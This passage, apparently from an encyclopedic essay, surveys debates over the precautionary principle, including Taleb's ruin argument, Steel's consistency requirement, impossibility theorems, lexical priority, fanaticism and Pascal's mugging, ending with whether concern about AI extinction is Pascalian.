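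The warning about creating another catastrophe makes his principle consistent, but it doesn't help when every policy risks catastrophe. In that case, his advice about irreversible harm is more helpful. He borrows the idea of an option from finance, where an investor pays a small sum now for the right to decide later. A government can likewise spend money to avoid a step it could never undo while scientists learn more about the danger.

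In the asteroid case, this suggests a row that the table left out. Governments can pay for telescopes to track asteroids, and build a powerful deflection system only if they find an asteroid on a collision course. Nobody can use a telescope to steer an asteroid toward Earth, and there would probably be decades of warning before a large asteroid hit. There may be much less warning for a comet, so waiting still carries some risk, but probably less than either choice in the original table.

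Sunstein recognizes that both acting and holding back can cause irreversible losses. Money spent on new power plants is gone even if the threat proves exaggerated. The choice then depends on which mistake people could still correct. If emissions cuts began to wreck the economy, governments could relax them within months, long before Manson's chain of events reached a nuclear war, whereas carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. People therefore have a reason to prefer the cuts even without a precise probability for either disaster.

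### Are there other remedies?

Both allowing and banning genetically modified crops could also carry risks. Sunstein notes that many people expect a ban to cause numerous deaths, because the crops promise cheaper and healthier food. Taleb and colleagues call the threat of famine a red herring, and compare this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They argue that hunger comes from bad economic and agricultural policy, and that there are safer ways to reduce it. They estimated that American ethanol production used over 40% of the country's corn, enough to feed two-thirds of a billion people. Instead of golden rice, a variety modified to supply a precursor of vitamin A, they suggest ordinary vitamin fortification.

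The reply that hunger has safer remedies is a good one if people adopt them. If a safer remedy would prevent the same hunger, nobody has to accept a risk of ruin to avoid it. But banning modified crops doesn't redirect any corn from fuel to food, and the people who would have eaten those crops still need food that reaches them. A fair comparison is with what would happen under the ban, which may be much worse than what a better government could arrange. The ruin argument can stand without this reply, since even a terrible famine would normally leave survivors who could recover. But its defenders would then be asking people to accept the famine, which Taleb and colleagues clearly don't want to do.

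They give a more general rule for genuine threats of ruin. The rule is to remove the cause, or put up barriers to stop harm from spreading, and to avoid new interventions whose side effects might be just as bad. This favors cutting emissions over most ways of engineering the climate. It is less useful for an asteroid, since nobody can remove the cause without the technology in dispute. Removing a cause too fast can also be dangerous. Much of the world's food depends on fertilizer made from natural gas, so a sudden end to fossil fuels could starve a great many people.

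The rule is hardest to follow when people have waited too long. Some propose cooling the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) consider this perhaps the most promising form of climate engineering, but they analyze a scenario in which it does great harm. The particles fall out within a year or two, so if the spraying stopped, the warming it had offset would return quickly. Taleb and colleagues want governments to cut emissions instead, which is the better choice while it can still work. After a certain point, the heat would remain even if all emissions stopped, and governments would have to compare the danger of spraying with the danger of the heat.

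## Can precaution be made consistent and proportionate?

Steel presents the critics' case as a dilemma. Critics consider weak precautionary principles trivial, because no reasonable person waits for complete certainty before acting, and strong ones self-defeating, for the reason Sunstein gave. Steel wants a principle that requires real precautions without forbidding them.

Steel rejects several easier answers. One is to ignore any threat that falls short of a fixed standard of evidence. This excludes fanciful threats, but the side effects of a precaution may meet the same standard, and then the principle still supports both taking the precaution and rejecting it. Another, suggested by Per Sandin, is to judge a precaution only in relation to the danger that prompted it. A surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation is guarding against infection, so on this view the growth of resistant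 bacteria doesn't count against the prescription. Steel sees no justification for leaving out a plausible and significant harm.

Other defenders appeal to the common belief that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. But regulation is itself a government action, so this belief would count against regulating. Steel also thinks Gardiner's restricted maximin rule avoids contradiction only by becoming trivial. Hardly anyone objects to a precaution that is sure to prevent a catastrophe at almost no cost, and environmental disputes are usually about expensive ones.

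### Steel's own principle

The most basic part of Steel's principle is a meta-principle, meaning a rule about which decision rules to use. It excludes any decision rule that scientific uncertainty could paralyze, such as postponing every precaution until someone has shown that its benefits exceed its costs. It doesn't specify particular policies, such as how much arsenic to allow in drinking water.

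Under his meta-principle, Steel places the usual combination of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. People can adjust all three to suit the case, within the limits of proportionality. Proportionality requires consistency, which means that a principle must not advise against its own precaution, and efficiency, which means that people should choose the less costly of the precautions that pass the consistency test.

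*Unifying 'the' Precautionary Principle?* (Rechnitzer, 2022) describes how Steel would choose a version of the principle. People first set a safety target and count any failure to meet it as the harm. They then adopt the least demanding standard of evidence that makes the principle consistent.

Thomas Boyer-Kassem's 2019 review of Steel's book quotes a version of the precautionary principle that Steel favors: if an activity could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism, people should phase it out or significantly restrict it. Greenhouse gas emissions qualify, because scientists understand how they warm the planet, and many millions of people could suffer severely. The same version then applies to the remedy. An effective carbon tax is estimated to cost 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050. Steel finds little basis for calling that an economic catastrophe, so the principle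 supports the tax without also counting against it.

A different standard of evidence would have given a different answer:

| Evidence required | Do emissions meet it? | Does the carbon tax meet it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can imagine a catastrophe | Yes | Yes, through a depression and a nuclear war | Contradiction |
| A scientifically plausible mechanism | Yes | No | Adopt the tax |
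| Complete certainty of catastrophe | No | No | No precaution |

Steel's procedure selects the middle row. Under this procedure, the strength of evidence needed against emissions depends partly on the side effects of the tax. This is odd, but it makes sense for a rule about when to act, since people should want better evidence of an illness before they try a more dangerous cure.

Sometimes no version of the principle can consistently recommend an action. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. If every version that would recommend a preemptive war also advises against it, then the precautionary principle can't justify the war. The asteroid case seems similar, because scientists understand how either choice could lead to extinction. Steel's principle would recommend neither. That is better than forbidding both, but governments would still need some other way to choose.

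Neil Manson objects that Steel never explains what a catastrophe is. Steel gives one example that most people would call catastrophic and one that most would not, but Manson asks what makes something a health or economic catastrophe, and how to compare the two. This is a serious gap, because the consistency of the climate example depends on the answer. A loss of 3.5% of today's world output is roughly $4 trillion a year, and could kill a great many people if it fell mainly on the poor. The gap is smaller for a principle limited to ruin, because an expensive tax clearly isn't extinction, even if people can argue about whether it is a catastrophe.

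Manson also suspects Steel of counting the same harm two or three times. Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists assess a new technology, how governments instruct their regulators, and which rule the regulators apply. A modified crop, for example, would face a cautious assessment and then a cautious rule, chosen under a policy that already favors caution.

Boyer-Kassem likes the book better, but notes that Steel applies the principle to more cases than he justifies. Steel's historical argument covers catastrophes that affect health and the environment, yet Steel also discusses war and riding a motorcycle without a helmet. Boyer-Kassem adds that anyone applying the principle must make value judgments.

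### A hundred small steps

Steel's consistency requirement deals with one precaution at a time. The philosopher Martin Peterson had argued in 2006 that precaution also conflicts with more general requirements of rational choice. He looked for a rule so weak that every advocate of precaution would have to accept it. Under his rule, people should prefer the option that is less likely to cause a catastrophe, provided that:

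- the possible catastrophes are equally bad;
- neither is so unlikely as to be negligible; and
- the difference in likelihood is large enough.

Peterson proved that this rule is inconsistent with a set of other conditions. One condition is that a better chance of some ordinary good can exactly offset some increase in the chance of catastrophe. Another is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) strengthened the result by using fewer and weaker assumptions. For instance, he assumes only that something can at least make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe, not that it can offset the increase exactly.

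Suppose a government's present policy carries a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The government can make up to 100 changes, each of which adds one in 100,000 to that chance and brings a large benefit, such as a cure for a common disease. Suppose also that the precautionary rule applies only to increases of at least one in 1,000.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe | Compared with the previous policy | Compared with policy 0 |
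|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 in 100,000 | | |
| 1 | 101 in 100,000 | Better | Better |
| 2 | 102 in 100,000 | Better | Better |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 99 | 199 in 100,000 | Better | Better |
| 100 | 200 in 100,000 | Better | Forbidden |

Each change is worth making, so by transitivity policy 100 is better than policy 0. But together the hundred changes add one in 1,000 to the chance of catastrophe, so the rule requires the government to prefer policy 0. The government's preferences are therefore circular. Many decision theorists consider such preferences irrational because a trader could exploit them. Someone who would pay a little for every change, and then pay to return to policy 0, could repeat the cycle indefinitely, losing money each time.

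The government could avoid this problem by refusing the first change, on the grounds that no benefit can make up for any increase in the chance of catastrophe. Most defenders of precaution don't want to go that far. Stefánsson points out that most people who have heard about the catastrophic risks of AI still support AI research, because they hope it will reduce road deaths and improve medical diagnoses.

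### Safe one by one, too dangerous together

Another way to make precaution consistent is to set a limit on the total risk. People would have to prefer any option below the limit to any option above it, but could weigh risks against benefits as usual when choosing among options below it. Stefánsson shows that this rule can be transitive, but it has a different problem.

Suppose the limit on the risk of ecological catastrophe is one in 1,000, and farmers want to use 200 chemicals, each with an independent one-in-100,000 chance of causing such a catastrophe. Each chemical is far below the limit and useful enough to approve, but together they carry a risk of about one in 500, twice the limit. A regulator who applies the limit to each chemical separately should therefore approve all 200, even though their combined risk is too high.

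This conflicts with a principle that Stefánsson finds very plausible, which implies that someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in each season should rather live in Boston all year. A few drinks may be a good idea on any one evening but a bad idea every evening, because the effects build up. So he limits the principle to cases where combining the choices doesn't change how likely or how bad each outcome is. The chemicals still cause a conflict, even if none of them reacts with any other.

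In practice, a regulator can't safely judge each chemical separately when a farmer applies to use it. She would have to consider together every chemical anyone might ever propose. She could instead keep a running total and stop approving chemicals when it reached the limit, but then she would have to reject the 101st chemical, however useful, although it was no more dangerous than the first.

Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by refusing to accept even one genuine risk of ruin. Stefánsson has since acknowledged that many decision rules besides precaution give inconsistent results when small harms accumulate.

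### Should defenders accept the trade-off?

Steel replied to Peterson that exact trade-offs make no sense where people have only rough information. Suppose they can rank outcomes only as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and the evidence for each as strong, partial, minimal or merely possible. Nobody could then calculate how much more evidence of an excellent outcome would exactly balance a little more evidence of a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to Peterson's version but not to Stefánsson's, which requires only that some benefit be large enough. People can know that a benefit is large enough without knowing what size would strike an exact balance.

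One of Boyer-Kassem's (2017) objections in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* is that Peterson's framework requires people to list every possible outcome in advance. If he is right, the theorem leaves out some of the cases where precaution matters most, such as the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer, which nobody had thought of beforehand. Stefánsson answers that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for such cases, precautionary or otherwise.

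Boyer-Kassem also thinks that Peterson's rule misrepresents precaution, because it takes into account only the most likely way for each option to end in catastrophe. His example is a leaking nuclear plant that can be repaired in two ways. One method would kill the repair team in one situation, which has a 10% chance of arising. The other would kill them in any of five situations, each with a 4% chance. Peterson's rule favors the second method because 4% is lower than 10%, although the second method's total risk is 20%. Stefánsson replies that people should treat the five situations as one, since they all have the same outcome. He also limits the rule to cases where each option could cause only one catastrophe. If precaution implies something false even in those simple cases, it can't be right in general.

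Boyer-Kassem's best objection is to Peterson's trade-off condition. Advocates of precaution believe that catastrophes are different in kind from ordinary losses, and that even enormous benefits can't compensate for them. The condition denies this, so its conflict with precaution is unsurprising. Stefánsson replies that even very different goods are sometimes comparable. Perhaps nobody can say how much pleasure is worth a given amount of freedom, but a life with far more pleasure and slightly less freedom may still be at least as good. He considers a complete ban on trade-offs too implausible to need much discussion, though he doubts he could persuade anyone who believes in one.

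In a further reply to Peterson, Boyer-Kassem (2017) maintained that nobody had shown precaution to be incoherent. He doubted that anyone could extend the theorem to values that people can't compare, but Stewart (2025) has since done this in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*. Stewart's trade-off condition is extremely weak, since it requires only that in at least one pair of options, the option considerably more likely to cause a catastrophe is still acceptable.

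Stewart's precautionary rule makes every such option unacceptable, so the contradiction follows almost immediately. A defender of precaution can no longer blame the conflict on the assumption that all values are comparable, but she can still reject the trade-off. Steel has told Stefánsson that he reads the impossibility results this way, as showing which other principles a defender has to give up. Peterson drew a stronger conclusion in *The precautionary principle should not be used as a basis for decision-making* (2007). He thinks precaution can guide what people believe, but not which action they choose.

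Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and applying precaution second. People would keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then choose cautiously among those. This would prevent them from choosing an option that no reasonable estimate supports, but it would also make precaution secondary, which few people worried about ruin would accept.

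### Putting catastrophe first

Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed the opposite order in 2021. They give avoiding catastrophe lexical priority, which means that no amount of ordinary benefit can make up for any increase in the probability of catastrophe. The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

Their model gives every outcome two scores. The first is −1 if the outcome is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The second measures ordinary costs and benefits. If an option has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, its expected first score is:

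(−1 × *p*) + (0 × (1 − *p*)) = −*p*

The option with the lowest probability of catastrophe therefore has the best first score. People compare the ordinary scores only if two options are equally likely to cause a catastrophe.

This rule avoids the cycle in the example of the hundred changes by keeping policy 0, because even the first change adds to the risk. It also gives an answer when every option is dangerous. In the asteroid case, it selects the choice less likely to cause extinction. The rule meets all the standard requirements of expected utility theory except continuity, which requires people to accept a small enough chance of any bad outcome for a good enough prize.

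*Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Steel and Bartha, extends the model to dividing resources among several possible catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad, the aim is to minimize the expected number of them. If the same money could reduce one risk from 3% to 1% or another from 10% to 9%, it should go to the first, even though the second risk is larger. For terminal catastrophes, after which nothing makes any difference, the aim is to minimize the probability that one ever happens. When the terminal catastrophe is extinction, this amounts to Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome for humanity.

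The model does not define what counts as a catastrophe, so people have to decide. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) discuss rules that exclude men who have sex with men from donating blood because HIV is more common among them. These rules are a precaution against infection, but they may also be discriminatory. Their generalized version of the model allows for ethical catastrophes as well as physical ones. Manson's complaint therefore applies to the lexical model too, except where everyone agrees on the catastrophe, as they would about extinction.

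### Stefánsson's trilemma

Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that the model must either permit choice cycles, lead to paralysis, or make trivial differences extremely important.

His main example is a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during a pandemic. Suppose it counts 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 9,999, and its economists predict an enormous saving from staying open, so the government keeps the economy open. Then another expert, whom everyone considers the least reliable, predicts 10,000. He might be right, so under the lexical rule this slight chance of one more patient reverses the decision, and no economic gain can justify keeping the economy open.

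A defender could say that the number matters because hospitals have room for only 9,999 patients, but then the difference is one patient without care. That is tragic for the patient, yet it hardly justifies ignoring every economic consequence.

The defender could instead make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns a tolerable outcome into a catastrophe. The government will then accept one more patient for a large enough gain, and then another, until the total is plainly catastrophic. The rule then requires it to prefer the policy it started with, so its preferences form a cycle. If it is unclear at some step whether the next policy is better, the rule could permit both policies, which still allows cycles, or permit neither, which leaves the government paralyzed.

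### Does the trilemma apply to extinction?

Stefánsson grants for the sake of argument that extinction is different. Humanity either dies out or survives, so a defender of precaution doesn't have to choose an arbitrary number of victims. Ruin in general is harder to define. Taleb and colleagues also want to prevent ecological ruin, but ecosystems can suffer more or less damage, so someone has to decide how much permanent damage counts as ruin. That choice has the same problem of arbitrariness as choosing the number of patients.

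Even where the harm is clear, its probability comes in degrees, and Stefánsson builds a second version of the trilemma on this. In his example, the biochemist Otto Rössler and others feared that the Large Hadron Collider would make a black hole, and they raised this before CERN started the machine in 2008. CERN found no danger, since the same kind of collision had happened naturally many times. Stefánsson thinks the experiment was justified, but he doesn't think anyone could be certain that Rössler was wrong. If running the collider was even slightly more likely to end humanity than leaving it off, the lexical rule required CERN to abandon the experiment, however much people might have learned from it.

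A de minimis threshold would allow CERN to ignore very small risks, but a tiny change in its estimate could still force it to cancel an experiment. Suppose the threshold is one in a billion and CERN's estimate is just below it. If another professor agrees with Rössler and this raises the estimate to just above the threshold, CERN has to cancel. A vague threshold leads back to cycles or paralysis. Stefánsson imagines God offering a government repeated boosts to economic growth, each in return for a slightly higher chance of extinction. No single increase in risk seems important, but enough of them add up to a risk that nobody would ignore.

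This second version applies to ruin-specific precaution. Taleb and colleagues would accept no benefit in return for a genuine chance of ruin, so they avoid the cycle but accept the extreme sensitivity. They would deny that the difference between no chance and a tiny chance is trivial, because they count ruin as an infinite loss. Stefánsson assumes that even extinction is only finitely bad, citing the philosopher John Broome's point that humans are a finite species on a finite planet. A defender of precaution can reject this assumption but would still have to compare probabilities in a case like the asteroid one, as the lexical rule does.

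Taken literally, the lexical rule would hardly ever let ordinary benefits count, because two policies almost never have exactly the same effect on the chance of extinction. Building a hospital instead of a stadium must change that chance by some minute amount, perhaps one in a trillion, and the city would have to choose whichever building was safer for the species, without considering the patients. In practice nobody could measure the difference, so people would treat the two as tied. Steel and Bartha accept something like this when they note that every model leaves out some unlikely events. But leaving them out also ignores small risks, and a hundred risks that are each too small to notice may be significant together.

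Stefánsson doesn't conclude that people should stop using the model. His examples assume more exact predictions than any government gets, and he accepts that the lexical rule may lead to better decisions than expected utility theory when time is short and nobody knows the probabilities. This defense is reasonable when one option is clearly more dangerous than another. It is much weaker in a case like the collider, where the whole dispute was about a probability nobody could distinguish from zero.

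## Does refusing every chance of ruin lead to fanaticism?

Refusing a chance of ruin that nobody can tell apart from zero needs a strong justification. Taleb and colleagues argue that small risks accumulate until ruin is certain, and that the harm of ruin is infinite. The accumulation argument works only for some risks, and the infinite-harm argument leads to a problem philosophers call fanaticism.

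### When small risks don't add up

If every exposure carries the same chance of ruin, the total chance does approach 100%. But people often make a technology safer as they use it. Suppose the risk starts at one in 10,000 and halves with each exposure. The total chance of ruin can't be more than the sum of the separate chances:

1/10,000 + 1/20,000 + 1/40,000 + ... = 1/5,000

Humanity would then have at least a 99.98% chance of surviving, however many exposures followed.

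More generally, let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the chance of ruin at each exposure, given survival up to that point. The chance of surviving them all is (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)... If every *p* is below 1, this product shrinks to zero only when the sum of the *p*s grows without limit. So ruin is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough:

| How a risk of 1 in 10,000 changes | Chance of ruin in the end |
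|---|---|
| It stays the same | 100% |
| It falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of its first value | 100%, but it takes about 10^3,010 exposures to reach even odds |
| It falls by 1% with each exposure | Just under 1% |
| It halves with each exposure | About 0.02% |

Whether real risks fall like this is a factual question. Engineers may make any one technology safer, but inventors keep producing new ones. Rendall expects the number of apocalyptic threats to grow as technology develops. He also cites a 10% chance of human extinction per century from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. If that rate never fell, humanity would have about a 35% chance of lasting another thousand years.

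The accumulation of risk over time can even be a reason to accept a chance of ruin. Suppose people face a 1-in-10,000 chance of ruin every year whatever they do. A new technology would halve that yearly risk, but introducing it carries a one-time 1-in-1,000 chance of ruin. After 20 years, the total risk is about 0.2% with or without the technology. After a century, it is about 0.6% with the technology and 1% without it. A rule against every action that might cause ruin would forbid the technology and leave people in more danger over the long run.

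### Is the harm of ruin infinite?

Taleb and colleagues count ruin as infinitely bad because the destruction lasts forever. But extinction deprives humanity only of the time it would otherwise have had. If other dangers carry a constant one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, humanity can expect about 10,000 more years. If each of those years matters about equally, losing them would be an enormous but finite loss.

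A constant risk makes ruin certain eventually, but it also makes humanity's expected future finite, so the two arguments conflict. If the risk falls fast enough to leave humanity a chance of lasting forever, the expected loss can be infinite, but ruin isn't certain. Both arguments can hold only if the risk falls slowly, as in the second row of the table.

As in the asteroid case, an infinite harm would make it impossible to rank dangerous options. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* describes a doctor whose patient will die without medicine. Three medicines would cure the disease, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. The doctor should obviously choose the third, but if a death counts as infinitely bad, all three are equally bad.

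### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Fanaticism means letting an arbitrarily small probability of an enormous gain or loss outweigh any ordinary good. Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) defines it for gains. A fanatic holds that for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some finite prize is big enough that winning it with that probability is better than the guaranteed benefit. Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) extends the definition to disasters, so that however bad an outcome is, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

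Pascal's wager, with its infinite reward, is the classic example of fanaticism. Banning infinities doesn't avoid the problem. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) described a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill 3^^^^3 people, a vast but finite number, if he doesn't get it.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many 3s, and 3^^^^3 is far larger, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. A common way of assigning probabilities treats a hypothesis as less likely the longer its shortest description is, but doesn't penalize it for the size of what it describes. The stranger can therefore increase the number of victims much faster than his threat becomes less believable. Multiplying the number of victims by the probability that the threat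 is real seems to show that one should hand over the money.

Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turned this into a dialogue between the mugger and Pascal. Pascal has ten livres in his wallet, worth one happy day to him. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can do magic and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days on average, and Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics.

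Someone who counts ruin as infinitely bad would be even easier to rob, because the mugger wouldn't need to think of a large number. Read would presumably call the threat mad and ignore it. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021), who asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint, is harder to dismiss because he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the realistic but minuscule chance that an everyday action will affect what happens to humanity.

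### Fifty thousand good deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a theory can avoid fanaticism only by accepting another implausible consequence. It must either permit passing up an arbitrarily large potential gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

In their example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. This seems a good deal. He then offers a hundred years, again lowering the probability by a thousandth of its value, and continues in the same way.

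| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who makes all of them has exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. There are only three ways to respond:

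- **Reckless:** accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is essentially fanaticism.
- **Timid:** hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Non-transitive:** hold that each ticket is better than the one before it, but that the last isn't better than the first.

The argument doesn't depend on the particular numbers. If a theory isn't timid, a large enough prize can always make up for a slight drop in probability. Enough slight drops can bring the probability arbitrarily close to zero, and by transitivity the last ticket is still better than the first.

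The same dilemma arises for losses. Someone who is reckless about losses would accept many certain years of suffering to avoid a tiny chance of sufficiently many more. Refusing every chance of ruin is more extreme. A reckless person still cares how small the chance is, because the smaller it is, the larger the loss must be to outweigh the same certain harm. If the loss is infinite, it matters only whether the chance is zero. Beckstead and Thomas call the corresponding attitude to gains "infinity obsession".

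In one thought experiment, our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that nobody can ever achieve anything of infinite value. They can either build an extremely good but finite utopia or keep looking for infinite value. If they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on the search. Each failure would make them more confident that the search was hopeless, but they would continue as long as they had any doubt.

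### Putting a limit on value

The most common way to avoid recklessness is to use a bounded utility function, which limits how good or bad any outcome can be. Suppose extinction is a million times worse than an ordinary disaster, and nothing can be worse than extinction. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction then counts as much as a one-in-1,000 chance of the ordinary disaster. People could weigh that risk against other things, and no mugger could make it count for more by naming a bigger number.

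A theory with such a limit is timid, and Beckstead and Thomas think this has strange results. In one example, people in a utopia have good evidence that people in the past were just as happy, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible history. They could give everyone alive a modest benefit if the official history is true, or give a few people a similar benefit if the conspiracy theory is true. If the official history is true, the world is already close to the upper limit, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. Helping a few people in the unlikely event of a conspiracy may therefore come out better, even though the theory was meant to stop people from chasing remote possibilities.

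The lower limit is more troubling for a theory about ruin. If a world already contains so much suffering that it is close to the limit, further catastrophes hardly count. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that extra years of bad life become less bad because there have been many others.

Recklessness has problems too, even without infinite prizes. For a reckless person, some prize is always large enough to justify worse odds, so the devil can build a gamble that she prefers to every one of its possible results. Whatever she won, she would trade it for another ticket to the same gamble. Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse any of the three responses, but they think their results can fairly be taken as support for giving up transitivity.

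### Wilkinson's defense

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism. His main example is a choice between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would certainly save a person from dying of malaria. The other does speculative research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The donation would have a tiny chance of making this research succeed and bringing infinitely many happy lives into existence. Wilkinson thinks it is better to support the research.

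He doesn't trust the intuition that this is absurd, because people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. In one experiment, participants wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk.

He also gives arguments that don't assume expected value theory. If fanaticism is false, some guaranteed benefit is at least as good as a tiny chance of any prize, however large. If the same tiny chance of a large enough prize is better than some smaller guaranteed benefit, then multiplying the prize and the guaranteed benefit by the same amount can change which option is better, even though the choice has the same structure. If no prize at those odds is better than even the smallest guaranteed benefit, there must be two probabilities, as close together as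 one likes, such that a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism with an example about the ancient Indus Valley. Suppose someone cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, and thinks a risky option is no better than a safe one. She is also uncertain how well life went in the Indus Valley, which neither option can affect. With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky option gives her a better chance of reaching any given total, so she has to prefer it. Yet she knows that if archaeologists told her exactly what had happened there, she would go back to thinking the risky option no better, whatever they had found. She would need years of research to reach a conclusion she can already predict, which Wilkinson finds more absurd than fanaticism.

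These arguments are not decisive. Russell concludes that the general principles behind this argument and a related one from Beckstead and Thomas are inconsistent with fanaticism, though narrower versions support it. In *Against being fanatical*, Birnbaum (2025) argues against fanaticism from an account of how people build normative theories.

Even if Wilkinson is right, it doesn't follow that people should refuse every chance of ruin, because fanaticism applies to gains as well as losses. A technology with a tiny chance of causing extinction may also have a tiny chance of saving a vast number of future lives. A fanatic would have to weigh the two chances against each other and might decide to take the risk.

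### Munthe's black hole

Fanaticism also affects how much people should spend on precaution. Munthe (2019), in *The Black Hole Challenge*, notes that everyone makes decisions with incomplete knowledge, and that deciding usually becomes more important than learning more at some point. A drug regulator eventually has to approve or reject a drug, and it is acceptable if the rules set that point somewhat arbitrarily. But if the possible harm is the end of humanity, nothing seems more important than making sure. Like a black hole, each such risk would then absorb all the money and effort people could have used for anything else.

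Steel's requirement to choose the less costly precaution doesn't solve this problem. It reduces the cost of reaching a given level of safety but doesn't determine what that level should be.

Munthe had raised the problem in two blog posts in 2015. In one, he asked why people who worry about existential risk aren't all attending mass. If a slight chance of human extinction justifies great sacrifices, he thought, so does a slight chance of hell. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in his 2016 book *Here Be Dragons*.

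Häggström replied in part with the familiar argument that rival gods cancel each other out. Munthe answers that people can also imagine many ways for humanity to end, so either these possibilities cancel out too, or people should spend everything on the first one they think of. In the latter case, they might as well walk into the first church they pass and stay there praying.

Häggström also argued that the evidence for religious threats is much poorer than the evidence for existential risks. Munthe objects that this assumes an arbitrary threshold. To decide how much evidence a threat needs before they take it seriously, people would have to know how much effort to spend investigating threats, which was the original question. This objection seems hasty, because Rendall's test of whether a threat has a well-understood mechanism gives people a reason to treat runaway warming differently from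 hell, and it doesn't depend on a research budget. But people would still need another way to decide how much to spend on the threats that pass the test.

Häggström said that he and others like him want only a moderate amount of work on existential risks. Munthe asks why they would stop there, since stakes as overwhelming as they claim seem to justify more.

Munthe proposes two limits. The first depends on finding an option that is good enough. Suppose people can use a new farming technology immediately, never use it, or study it for various lengths of time before deciding. If one of the shorter studies is good enough, studying it less would be irresponsible, and studying it longer becomes much harder to justify. "Good enough" has to be a fixed standard, because an overwhelming threat would pull any compromise between the available options toward spending everything. Munthe thinks, for example,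 that people shouldn't give up on clean drinking water to fund an escape to other stars, but he admits that he hasn't worked out what the standard is.

His other limit is practical. He recommends deciding in advance when a project to reduce an existential risk will finish and when people should abandon it, because people are reluctant to start an ambitious project with no clear end and reluctant to stop one already under way. These points can be somewhat arbitrary, as long as they work reasonably well. Munthe finds this slightly more promising, since nobody has to prove that the limit is exactly right. It is sensible advice for a government agency, but it doesn't solve the theoretical problem.

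Another reason not to spend everything on precaution is that doing so would be dangerous. A society that stopped funding schools and hospitals to track asteroids would soon lose the ability to track them. Beckstead and Thomas similarly suggest that even people obsessed with infinite value would mostly do what helps civilization survive and flourish, though for odd reasons. Their main reason to avoid smoking, for instance, would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to give them infinite value.

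### Very large but finite stakes

Rendall avoids most of these problems by treating extinction as an enormous but finite loss. He compares precaution to house insurance, which can be worth buying against a small chance of disaster, but not at any price. Suppose an extra $500,000 of cover costs $200 a year. One adviser puts the yearly chance of a fire at one in 10,000, and another at one in 1,000. The homeowner thinks the first adviser is 60% likely to be right and the second 40%. The cover is then worth about $230 a year to her, so she should buy it at $200, even though the less worried adviser is probably right, but not at $300.

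Finite stakes also let people compare probabilities again, so Smith's doctor can choose the safest medicine. They limit how much is worth spending on each risk, too. The first telescopes find the asteroids that are easiest to see, and later ones find fewer, so at some point the money would do more good elsewhere.

This doesn't completely remove the risk of fanaticism. If extinction is as bad as eight billion deaths, then a one-in-eight-billion chance of it is as bad as one death. But if extinction also prevents the lives of 100 trillion future people, and those lives count equally, then a chance of around one in 100 trillion is as bad as one death. The more future people someone counts, the closer she comes to the position of the mugger's victim. Still, the number of future people doesn't grow just because somebody makes a larger threat.

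### Is worrying about AI Pascalian?

Critics sometimes dismiss concern about human extinction from AI as a Pascal's mugging. The usual reply is that the probability isn't tiny. Many researchers put it at several percent or more, and few people would call it fanatical to worry about a 5% chance of dying. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post about Pascal's mugging, objects that people now use the term for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. In the original case, the probability is so small that people would ordinarily ignore it.

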